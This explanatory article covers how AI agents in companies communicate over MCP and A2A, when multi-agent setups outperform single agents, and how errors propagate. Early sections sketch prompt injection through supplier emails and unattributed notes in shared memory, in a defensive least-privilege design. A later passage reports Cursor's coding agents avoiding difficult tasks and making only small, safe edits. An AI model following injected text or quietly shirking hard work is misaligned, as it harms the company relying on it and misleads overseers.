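# Agent-to-agent communication in companies: what coordination gains and what risks it adds

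## What agents in a company say to one another, and through which channels

Agent-to-agent communication is the exchange of tasks, data and results between AI agents without a person relaying each item. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool (software such as a database query or a program that sends email), and reads the result before choosing the next one. This definition includes a chatbot that looks up an order, finds it missing and opens a ticket with the warehouse, but not one that only answers questions.

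A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, or share files or memory, to complete a task. Many of these systems include an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. Handing work to an agent differs from calling a tool such as a ledger query, which runs the way its programmer wrote it. The agent gets a request, usually in plain language, and works out how to meet it. It may use tools the request doesn't mention or pass some of the work to another agent.

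Agents mostly exchange ordinary office messages: requests and the documents that go with them, questions in reply, progress updates and results.

### A refund and four agents

In this invented example, a manufacturer with several hundred suppliers gets an email from one of them. The supplier complains that the manufacturer charged it twice for the same late delivery, and it wants 1,840 euros back. The manufacturer has four agents for such cases, and the jobs they do are fairly common.

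| Agent | May read | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Emails from suppliers | Summarise a request and pass it on |
| Records agent | The ledger | Answer questions about charges and payments, without changing any entry |
| Payments agent | The instruction it receives and the list of supplier bank accounts | Issue refunds to accounts on that list |
| Orchestrator | Whatever the other three return | Send tasks to the other three, with no access of its own to mailbox, ledger or bank |

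The company divided the agents' jobs by least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Anyone can write to the supplier mailbox, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection, which is text meant to make an agent that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. If the intake agent could also issue refunds, a well-written email could get it to pay a stranger. The company therefore lets only a separate agent, which never reads outsiders' emails, make payments.

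The orchestrator then reconnects the two, because the system's purpose is to turn emails into payments. So what an outsider can bring about depends both on the permissions in the table and on what the agents pass to one another and how they pass it.

### Messages, protocols and shared files

Inside a single program, the simplest channel is a direct message. A developer builds several agents with a framework such as AutoGen or CrewAI, and the program copies text from one agent's output into the next agent's input. One team owns both agents, so it can pick any message format. For example, the orchestrator can send the records agent a direct message to find out whether the company charged a supplier twice in March.

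Delegation gets awkward when agents run in separate programs, and more so when different companies built them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services kept having to write new integration code for each pair of agents. A protocol replaces that code with a common format for requesting, tracking and returning work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how Eon, a cloud data company, had to move three of its assistant's specialist agents out of the process they shared. Her team put them behind A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, to avoid writing a separate interface contract for each. The A2A Protocol project makes a similar distinction and points developers to whatever their framework provides for an agent's own sub-agents.

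Agents can communicate through shared files and shared memory, where one agent writes a note and another reads it an hour or a month later. A message normally has a sender, a recipient and a time, but a note in a shared file has no addressee, and it shows who wrote it and when only if someone built the file to record that. Suppose the manufacturer lets the intake agent and the orchestrator keep a common file on each supplier, and the intake agent adds a line about the supplier's preferred bank account. The orchestrator may read that line months later with nothing to show that the claim came from an email.

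### Who can message whom

Developers also decide which agents may reach which others, and four arrangements cover most designs.

In an independent arrangement, agents work without messaging one another, and a person or a simple program gathers the results at the end. This is not strictly a multi-agent system, and it is mainly useful as a baseline for comparing the other arrangements. In a centralised arrangement, such as the refund system, agents communicate only with an orchestrator. If the records agent needs an invoice number from the email, it has to request it from the orchestrator, which gets it from the intake agent.

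In a peer-to-peer arrangement, agents message one another directly, without a go-between. The records agent would send its question straight to the intake agent. The intake agent could also write straight to the payments agent, which could put company money at risk. A hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator to divide up the work but allows some direct messages, perhaps between intake and records but not to payments.

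The number of routes grows faster when agents can all message one another than when they communicate through an orchestrator. Ten agents under an orchestrator need ten routes, while ten that can all message one another have 45 and twenty have 190 (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* agents). Which arrangement gets the most work done depends on the task.

A diagram of the arrangement can also be misleading. If a centralised system has a folder that every agent can read and write to, any agent can influence any other without going through the orchestrator, even though the diagram still shows a centralised system.

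### MCP and A2A

Two open standards now cover these connections, and they are easy to mix up because the same agent often uses both.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024 to solve what *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calls the N × M problem. Without a standard, each agent needs a separate connector for each system it uses, so connecting four agents to six business systems takes 24 connectors. With a standard, each agent and each system needs one adapter, for a total of ten.

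*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP connection into a host, a client and a server. For the records agent, the host is the application the agent runs in. The client is the component of the host that looks up what the server offers and sends it requests, and the server provides access to the ledger. A server can offer tools (functions to run), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates for the exchange). Following the principle of least privilege, the ledger's server would offer a function for looking up charges but none for changing them.

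OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

A2A is a standard that lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. According to Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. IBM merged its competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026 and was incompatible with much of what came before. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. In August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP.

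Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP as vertical, connecting an agent to its tools, and A2A as horizontal, connecting peer agents. In the deployment they regard as typical, an orchestrator queries its own company's databases over MCP, then uses A2A to hand billing or compliance review to agents that other organisations run. Anbiaee and colleagues examine two other designs for communication between peers. Agora lets agents negotiate their own formats as they go, and the Agent Network Protocol gives agents decentralised identifiers so that they can establish identity without a central authority.

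### One A2A task from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer rents its payments agent from a payment firm, so the orchestrator has to reach it over A2A. Lotfi and colleagues divide such an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination.

The orchestrator learns about an A2A agent from its agent card, a document that states the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The payment firm publishes the card as a small file at a fixed place on its domain, and the orchestrator fetches it. The card lists ways to connect in order of preference, and the orchestrator uses the first one it supports. The firm writes the names, tags and examples that describe each skill, so an entry about supplier refunds is the firm's own claim about what its agent can do. The firm can also sign the card, which lets the orchestrator detect tampering.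 Trusting the organisation that signed it is a separate decision, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so the orchestrator needs the domain in advance or a catalogue that somebody else maintains.

The orchestrator logs in with a method listed on the card, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller) or OAuth 2.0 (a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password). The login covers only that connection, a limit that matters more as work passes through several agents.

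The orchestrator then sends the payments agent a message asking it to refund 1,840 euros to the supplier, with the ledger extract attached. The payments agent can reply directly, which ends the exchange without creating a task. For anything longer, it opens a task with an ID and a state that the orchestrator can look up.

During execution, the task's state changes from "submitted" to "working". The orchestrator can track progress by asking at intervals, by holding a connection open for live updates, or by leaving an address for the payments agent to notify. Published guidance conflicts on when the send operation returns. Ghumare describes an operation that, by default, returns only when the task ends or pauses, but one circulating copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires it to return immediately. A team would do well to test its own software before handing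 over a twenty-minute job.

People can step back in when a task is interrupted. If the ledger extract lacks an invoice number, the payments agent sets the task to "input required". If the refund needs a credential or somebody's approval, it sets the task to "authorisation required". The orchestrator can supply what is missing, refuse, or put its own task on hold and pass the request upwards until it reaches someone who can decide. Ghumare notes that entering the "authorisation required" state does not itself grant permission, and that agents must not assume a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task. Pausing is optional, and the protocol does not limit how often a task can pause and resume.

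The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It then accepts no more messages, so a follow-up question requires a new task. The output, here a refund receipt, comes back as an "artifact", the protocol's term for whatever a task produced. The orchestrator can request cancellation while the work is running, but the A2A Protocol specification requires the other agent only to attempt it. The attempt may achieve little if a bank transfer has already gone out.

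### Opaque execution

Over all six stages, the orchestrator gets a card, a task ID, a series of states and a receipt, but no record of which tools the payments agent used, how it reasoned, or whether it passed the job to another agent. A2A's designers intended this and named it opaque execution. An early version of the A2A Protocol specification, 0.2.1, already described the agents it connects as "potentially opaque".

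Hiding its agent's internal workings lets the payment firm offer the agent to strangers without exposing its fraud checks or its choice of model, and replace either without breaking a customer's software. However, "completed" is only a status reported by the agent, and A2A gives the orchestrator no way to verify it. If the payments agent skipped a check on the account number, the task would look the same to the orchestrator.

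Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as tool providers that the host fully controls, and A2A agents as autonomous peers that hide their internal state by design. They attribute A2A's larger attack surface (all the points where an outsider can influence a system or extract data from it) partly to that difference and partly to weaknesses in the specification, which mostly concern identity and authority.

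Opacity limits the delegating agent more than it limits the company. When the manufacturer runs both agents, its engineers can log what each one does, even if the orchestrator can't see it. But if the payment firm runs one of them, the engineers see only what the firm chooses to share about that agent.

### How far A2A has spread

Announcements about A2A's progress tend to lead with its count of 150 supporting organisations. On the protocol's first anniversary, the Linux Foundation reported that more than 150 organisations were "supporting" it, up from more than 50 in April 2025 (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). The foundation had reported more than 100 companies when it took over the project in June 2025. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation was still saying "over 150".

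Support in this sense means endorsement, which an organisation can give without running any agents over A2A. Several of the largest supporters listed (AWS, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce) sell software for building agents, so they have their own reasons to back a common standard. According to the anniversary statement, A2A is also in production use in supply chain, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but the statement includes no count of deployments and no named user. Its most concrete news is that Microsoft and AWS have built A2A into their cloud platforms. This makes the protocol easy for their customers to adopt, but the statement has no figure for how many have done so.

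Membership figures for the host foundation are even less useful for judging A2A adoption. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, but A2A was not part of the foundation for most of that period, and members may have joined for MCP or another project.

Some named companies use A2A in production. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its phone operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Huawei's assistant and others so that users can start messages and calls by asking for them. Eon's three specialists are much closer to the refund example than the other two, since they do office work inside one company's product. All three accounts come from the foundation that hosts the protocol,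 and they show that A2A works for some companies but not whether it works for a typical one.

Independent measures are scarcer and much smaller. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid agent cards, or roughly one per 116,000 domains. That is a fair count for the public internet, but the method cannot find agents on private networks, where most of them probably are. The Mitsubishi Research Institute believes organisations still use agents mainly internally and sees trade between companies' agents as a future prospect, according to Mynavi News' *三菱総合研究所、AIエージェント同士が自律取引する「A2A経済」を提言* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, puts use among AI firms at 5 out of 22, a small group that does not represent companies in general.

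None of these figures measures how many companies run A2A in production, but endorsement is clearly well ahead of demonstrated use. A company that adopts the protocol today will probably find the software ready but rather few agents to call, at least on the public internet.

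## When several agents get more done than one

The manufacturer's refund system gains very little speed from having four agents. The intake agent has to read the email before the records agent can look up the charge, and the payments agent can't start until both have finished, so most of the agents spend most of their time waiting. The company divided the work for security rather than speed.

Now suppose the manufacturer wants to check a year of invoices from 300 suppliers against their contracts. Each supplier's invoices can be checked separately, so ten agents could take 30 suppliers each and finish in about a tenth of the time one agent would need. Whether several agents do better than one depends a good deal on which of these two jobs the work resembles.

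### Where the gain comes from

The invoice job gains from parallel work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a real example. The company, which makes the Claude models, asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. A lead agent split the job among several others, and they found the answers. A single agent that searched for one thing after another failed to find them.

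Agents can also gain from having separate working memories. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its reasoning tends to get worse as that text gets longer. An agent that reads one supplier's contract doesn't have 299 others in its context window. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPD-RAG* by giving every document in a collection its own agent, with a coordinator to issue instructions and a final step to merge the findings. On 102 questions that each needed evidence from every document in a collection, the system scored 58.1 out of 100, against 32.8 for a single agent that searched the whole collection.

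However, a single model that read all the documents at once scored 68.0. Splitting up the work was therefore a way to save money. It cost 38% as much as reading everything, partly because the document agents ran on a cheaper model.

The case for giving each agent its own role and instructions is weaker than the popularity of this approach suggests. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test on a simulated Mars rover, with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The specialists did no better than one model with all the information, and they used more time and computation. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports a more favourable result. A group of specialists built on an older model, Llama 3.1, reached 57% on a set of maths problems, compared with 51.9% for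 a single agent using the same model. But the specialists started at 15.9% and overtook the single agent only after adapting through practice problems, so assigning roles was not enough on its own.

Finally, one agent can check another's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this in a large experiment at Google and MIT. When an orchestrator or the other agents checked each result, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average compared with a single agent, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where answers are mostly numbers and easier to verify. Yet those same groups completed about as many tasks as the single agent (between 45% and 48%, against 47%), so something offset the benefit of checking.

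### What the messages cost

A single agent can use everything it has read and done, up to the limit of its context window. When it hands work to another agent, it has to compress all of that into a message, and the second agent doesn't see what the message leaves out. In the refund case, the intake agent might summarise a long email as "supplier reports double charge for late delivery, wants 1,840 euros". If the email also mentioned that the supplier had already accepted a credit note for half the amount, the payments agent would not receive that information.

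In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave the other agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic made the lead agent give each agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

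Longer instructions preserve more information but cost more, because providers charge by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write. One model writes each message and another reads it. The message then usually stays in the second agent's context, where the model processes it again at every later step. Coordination overhead is the extra computation that a group of agents uses compared with a single agent on the same task.

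### An illustrative model

A small formula shows how these gains and costs pull against each other. The numbers are invented, and the formula deals only with time:

*T*(*n*) = *S* + *P*/*n* + *c* · *m*(*n*)

*T*(*n*) is the time *n* agents need for a job. *S* is the work that must be done in sequence, here 10 minutes, and *P* is the work the agents can divide among themselves, here 60 minutes. The last term is the time spent on communication. The agents handle *m*(*n*) messages one after another, and each message takes *c* = 0.5 minutes.

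An orchestrator sends each of the *n* agents one task and gets one result back, so the number of messages is *m* = 2*n*. If the agents work peer-to-peer and each sends one message to every other, *m* = *n*(*n* − 1). A single agent sends no messages and needs 70 minutes.

| Agents | Through an orchestrator | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 4 | 29 minutes | 31 minutes |
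| 8 | 25.5 minutes | 45.5 minutes |
| 12 | 27 minutes | 81 minutes |

With four agents, the arrangement hardly matters. With twelve, the peers exchange 132 messages and take longer than one agent working alone. The orchestrator's group is fastest with eight agents, so it is also slower with twelve. Adding agents can't bring the total time below the 10 minutes of sequential work. A job like the refund is nearly all sequential, so there is little work to divide among agents.

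Several agents can also finish a job sooner while doing more work in total. Four agents under an orchestrator finish a 70-minute job in 29 minutes, but their combined working time is 74 minutes. For twelve peer agents, the combined time is 136 minutes.

The peer-to-peer column depends heavily on the assumption that agents take turns handling messages. If all twelve peers could read their messages at the same time, the job would take 20.5 minutes, less than under the orchestrator, although the total work would still be 136 minutes. The formula also assumes that the agents divide the work evenly. The slowest part tends to determine how long the job takes, and Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for every agent in a batch to finish before continuing. The formula also leaves out mistakes.

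### 260 controlled comparisons

Most comparisons between one agent and several give the group different instructions or more computation, so it's hard to tell what made the difference. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied only the arrangement and the model. They compared a single agent with the four arrangements described earlier (independent, centralised, peer-to-peer and hybrid), which usually had three working agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that ranged from office work to programming. One model's maker withdrew it before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations in total. Older summaries, including Akay and colleagues', cite an earlier version of the study with 180.

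The changes in this table are relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Highest reported change | Lowest reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (peer-to-peer) | −35% (independent) |
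| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peer-to-peer) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all of these, the average change was −0.3%. That average is almost useless on its own for judging whether the arrangement matters, because the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points. The right arrangement nearly doubled the success rate on one kind of work, while every arrangement seriously hurt performance on another.

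Financial analysis gained from several agents because its parts can be done separately. In the logs, the single agent searched for merger news, opened some company filings, and then followed further leads one by one without covering enough ground. Under an orchestrator, one agent took regulation and news, another took the filings, and a third looked at effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

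The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item, in three steps. The orchestrator split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes only a moment to look up, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Because the token budget was fixed, the tokens the agents spent on messages left fewer for planning.

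The −70.0% that people often quote against multi-agent systems comes from independent agents, which exchange no messages. Groups that communicated did considerably better on the planning tasks, though they still lost between 39% and 50%. The independent agents also came last on four of the other five benchmarks. These results support letting agents communicate if a company has already decided to use several, but they are a much weaker argument for using several in the first place.

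Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58% for independent agents, 263% for peer-to-peer, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid. These figures are based on the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, which averaged 7.2 for a single agent and 44.3 for a hybrid group. They therefore don't measure the increase in a company's bill, although the bill probably rises too, since the success rate per token under an orchestrator was about a third of the single agent's. It's unclear how that fits with the budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, which was the same for every arrangement. The messages between agents may not have counted towards that budget, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

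### The 45% threshold

To find out what drives these differences, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor, such as the model's general ability, the number of tools or the number of agents, affects the success rate. From this they derived the rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks, because a good single agent leaves the group little to improve while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same.

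The threshold is the point at which two terms of the equation cancel out. The first is the effect of adding agents (+0.040), and the second is how much that effect shrinks as the single agent gets better (−0.236). Dividing the first by the second and ignoring the sign gives 0.170 standard deviations from the average, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

On the two programming benchmarks (fixing software faults and command-line tasks), the rule was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The later peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in its abstract.

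That modest description seems right, because the statistics behind the exact number are rather shaky. The +0.040 could easily be zero or even negative (its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155), and the threshold moves with it. The −0.236 is also less certain after adjusting for the similarity between results from the same benchmark. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. Kim and colleagues describe the saturation effect as their most robust finding, but the term that passes the stricter test is the single agent's score by itself. That result shows that tasks which suit one agent tend to go well in any arrangement, a different and less surprising claim.

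A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that adding agents will help, either. The single agent completed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, well under the threshold, and the best group improved on that by 1.7%. The rule is more useful for deciding against extra agents than for deciding to add them.

### What "17 times the errors" means

Another figure from the study is cited more widely than it should be. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peer-to-peer groups, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents get 17 times as many answers wrong as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

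These trace-level figures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from logs (traces) of what the agents did, measure how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong. The task-level figure is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent agents, which failed on 63% of tasks against the single agent's 53.4%, it is 1.18. The task-level figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many more jobs will go wrong, while the trace-level figures matter more for the computing bill.

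Error amplification was not significant in the regression, either by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It was significant in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022, and 0.030 on the stricter test), which suggests that it does more harm on tasks a single agent already does well. I would be cautious about all of these results, if only because the regression uses one value of error amplification for each of the five arrangements, the same on all six benchmarks. It treats overhead and the other measures of coordination the same way, and five values of each are very few for separating their effects.

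### How far to trust the study

The equation predicts only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures together add very little.

The equation is better at ranking arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations. But Kim and colleagues also tried it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best with all three, but the hybrid didn't come first with any of them.

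The results on the two programming benchmarks come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so their margin of error is around 20 percentage points. The choice of models is also a limitation, since stronger ones have overtaken all nine. The contrast between financial analysis and sequential planning is still fairly reliable, because it is very large, is based on 50 and 100 tasks per configuration, and has a plausible explanation in the logs.

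### Larger budgets at Anthropic and Cursor

Companies that build multi-agent systems report much bigger gains, but all their figures in this part are self-reported. Anthropic's research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leads several Claude Sonnet 4 agents, beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Kim and colleagues found a gain of 0.2% for the centralised arrangement on web research, which is similar work.

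The tests and the models differ, but the amount of computation probably explains a large part of the difference in results. Kim and colleagues held computation constant. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent: about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times. Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to their using enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of a public web-research benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

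The gain is still real, because a single agent eventually runs out of context window, while several agents can use a large token budget at the same time. Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions, but that figure combines the effects of running several agents at once and letting each agent use several tools at once. The company has to pay for the extra tokens, so using several agents makes sense when the work is valuable enough to cover that cost. In June 2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit because it has fewer independent parts than research.

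Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used multiple agents for programming anyway. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on a single project. They wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, or very roughly a million tokens per line.

Cursor settled on a hierarchy, which Willison (2026) describes in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. An earlier attempt without a hierarchy apparently went badly. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a third-party summary, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three because they kept waiting for locks, which stop two agents from changing the same thing at once. The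 agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. This fits the peer-to-peer column of the illustrative model, though waiting for a lock is a different kind of delay from reading a message.

The two companies' accounts are good evidence that large groups of agents can work. But neither company ran a controlled comparison like the one Kim and colleagues did, so it is hard to judge how much the coordination itself contributed.

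### How many agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) studied the effect of group size in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, whose title refers to Frederick Brooks's book, known for observing that adding people can slow a software project down. They had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, with the same roles and instructions throughout, and counted tokens. Tokens per agent fell as the group grew to around eight agents, then rose.

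This result doesn't support a recommendation to use eight agents, because dividing total tokens by the number of agents makes a large group look efficient even when its total is high. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight agents used 400,000 (invented figures), the average per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in group size. The measure leaves out how good the applications were and how long they took. The illustrative model also has its minimum at eight, but this is a coincidence.

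Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer in the peer-to-peer arrangement. They suggest that under a fixed budget, using more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for reasoning. Cursor ran hundreds of agents, but its budget was far from fixed. The right number seems to depend on the task, the model and the money available, so a company will have to find it by testing.

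### Whether stronger models shrink the gain

If extra agents are unnecessary when a single agent can succeed, better models should gradually remove the need for them. There is decent evidence for this when the task stays the same. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. In the experiment by Akay and colleagues, a model that could hold all the documents at once beat the group that had divided them up.

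Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with the same score for general ability. Working alone on web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Pro on 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 34%. The best groups of each model reached 48%, 50% and 48%, respectively. GPT-5.2 gained very little, perhaps nothing beyond chance, while the two Gemini models' success rates rose by around 40%, far more than the older models' did on average. How much a model gains from working in a group seems to depend less on its general ability than on how well it already does the particular job.

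Companies also give better models harder jobs. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post, reports that a single agent failed to build a web browser before Cursor tried a group, which grew to thousands of agents. In Fortune (2026), Cursor credits newer models with staying coherent for longer, which makes larger groups workable. So even if a better model makes a group unnecessary for one task, the company may then take on a harder task that needs one.

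Better models aren't reliably better at working with others. In the tests behind *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents sharing a workload did much worse than one agent doing all of it. Diyi Yang, the senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the agents lost nearly half their capability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were explicitly told to help, and the more capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Newer models may do better, since developers now have a commercial reason to train them to cooperate.

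### More output and more finished work

Cursor's million lines of code are a measure of output, not of how well the browser works. The second half of the study by Wu and colleagues shows that the two can differ. They compared a group of agents under a coordinator with a single programming agent, Claude Code, on five web applications. Claude Code wrote more working lines of code (765 on average, against 697) but completed slightly less of the required functionality (82.0% against 85.7%). The group also took longer (215 seconds against 160), although speed is usually the main reason to use several agents. With only five applications, the difference in completion could well be chance, but a comparison by lines of code would have favored Claude Code, which completed less.

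In a company, work usually isn't finished until a person has accepted it, and adding agents doesn't make that person faster. Suppose the job in the illustrative model is a report on one supplier, and an employee needs 30 minutes to review each report. A single agent takes 70 minutes per report and produces about seven in an eight-hour day, so the employee has time to spare. Four agents under an orchestrator take 29 minutes per report and produce about sixteen, the most the employee can review in a day, so the amount of finished work more than doubles.

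With eight agents, a report takes 25.5 minutes and the group produces nearly nineteen a day, but the employee still reviews only sixteen. The manufacturer pays for four more agents, and either unread reports pile up by almost three a day or the employee starts to skim. The manufacturer would gain more by having the agents attach the invoice line and the contract clause behind each claim. If that cut the review to 20 minutes, the employee could check 24 reports a day, and the four extra agents would be worth paying for.

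## How mistakes spread between agents

Mistakes can spread between agents without an attacker. If the first of four agents misreads a contract, the mistake may pass through three summaries before an employee reviews the final report, and by then it probably sounds more certain than it did at the start. The employee usually sees only what the last agent wrote.

### One wrong entry in the ledger

Suppose an accountant at the manufacturer enters the 1,840-euro charge for the late delivery, then enters it again by mistake a week later. The second entry is marked "provisional" in the ledger because nobody has matched it to a payment, and the company never collects the second charge. But the monthly statement to suppliers, which is drawn from the same ledger, lists both charges. The supplier concludes from the statement that it has paid twice and writes its email in good faith.

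The intake agent summarises the email correctly, and the orchestrator asks the records agent whether the company charged this supplier twice in March. The records agent finds two entries and replies, "Yes, 1,840 euros on 4 March and 1,840 euros on 11 March," but leaves out the word "provisional". Because the reply matches the email, the orchestrator tells the payments agent to refund a "confirmed duplicate charge". The payments agent can't read the ledger, and it sends the supplier 1,840 euros that the company never took.

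The ledger showed the uncertainty, but the records agent dropped it when turning an entry into a sentence. The match between the email and the ledger made things worse because it looked like confirmation, even though both came from the same mistaken entry.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that worked in sequence on a forecast. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without a clear error signal. In the refund case, the company gets a "completed" status and a receipt.

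### Five steps at 95%

The refund takes five steps: the summary, the question, the lookup, the decision and the payment. If each step is right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the refund, about 77% of refunds (0.95⁵) will go right.

If a check after every step catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the five-step chain succeeds with a probability of 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

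Both results assume independent errors. For the five steps, this means that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The assumption does little harm here, because if all five steps tend to fail on the same difficult emails, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer refunds and the success rate is higher than 77%.

The assumption matters much more for the checks. Suppose the checker runs on the same model as the agent it checks and can't recognise half of the agent's mistakes. If it catches 80% of the rest, the error rate per step falls only to 3%, and adding a second checker with the same blind spots lowers it very little further.

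| Check after each step | All five steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| One checker, independent errors | 95% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 99% |
| One checker that shares half the blind spots | 86% |
| Two checkers that share the same half | 88% |

A constant 95% success rate per step is probably too optimistic for long jobs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures, including work on programming agents whose performance fell faster and faster as their conversations grew. The agents re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Only two of the 27 papers deal mainly with coordination between agents, so most of this evidence concerns agents working alone.

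### Shared blind spots

Tests with exam questions suggest that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not always select it.

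A company that runs all its agents on one model should expect at least as much overlap in mistakes as those different models showed. Buying from a second provider may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

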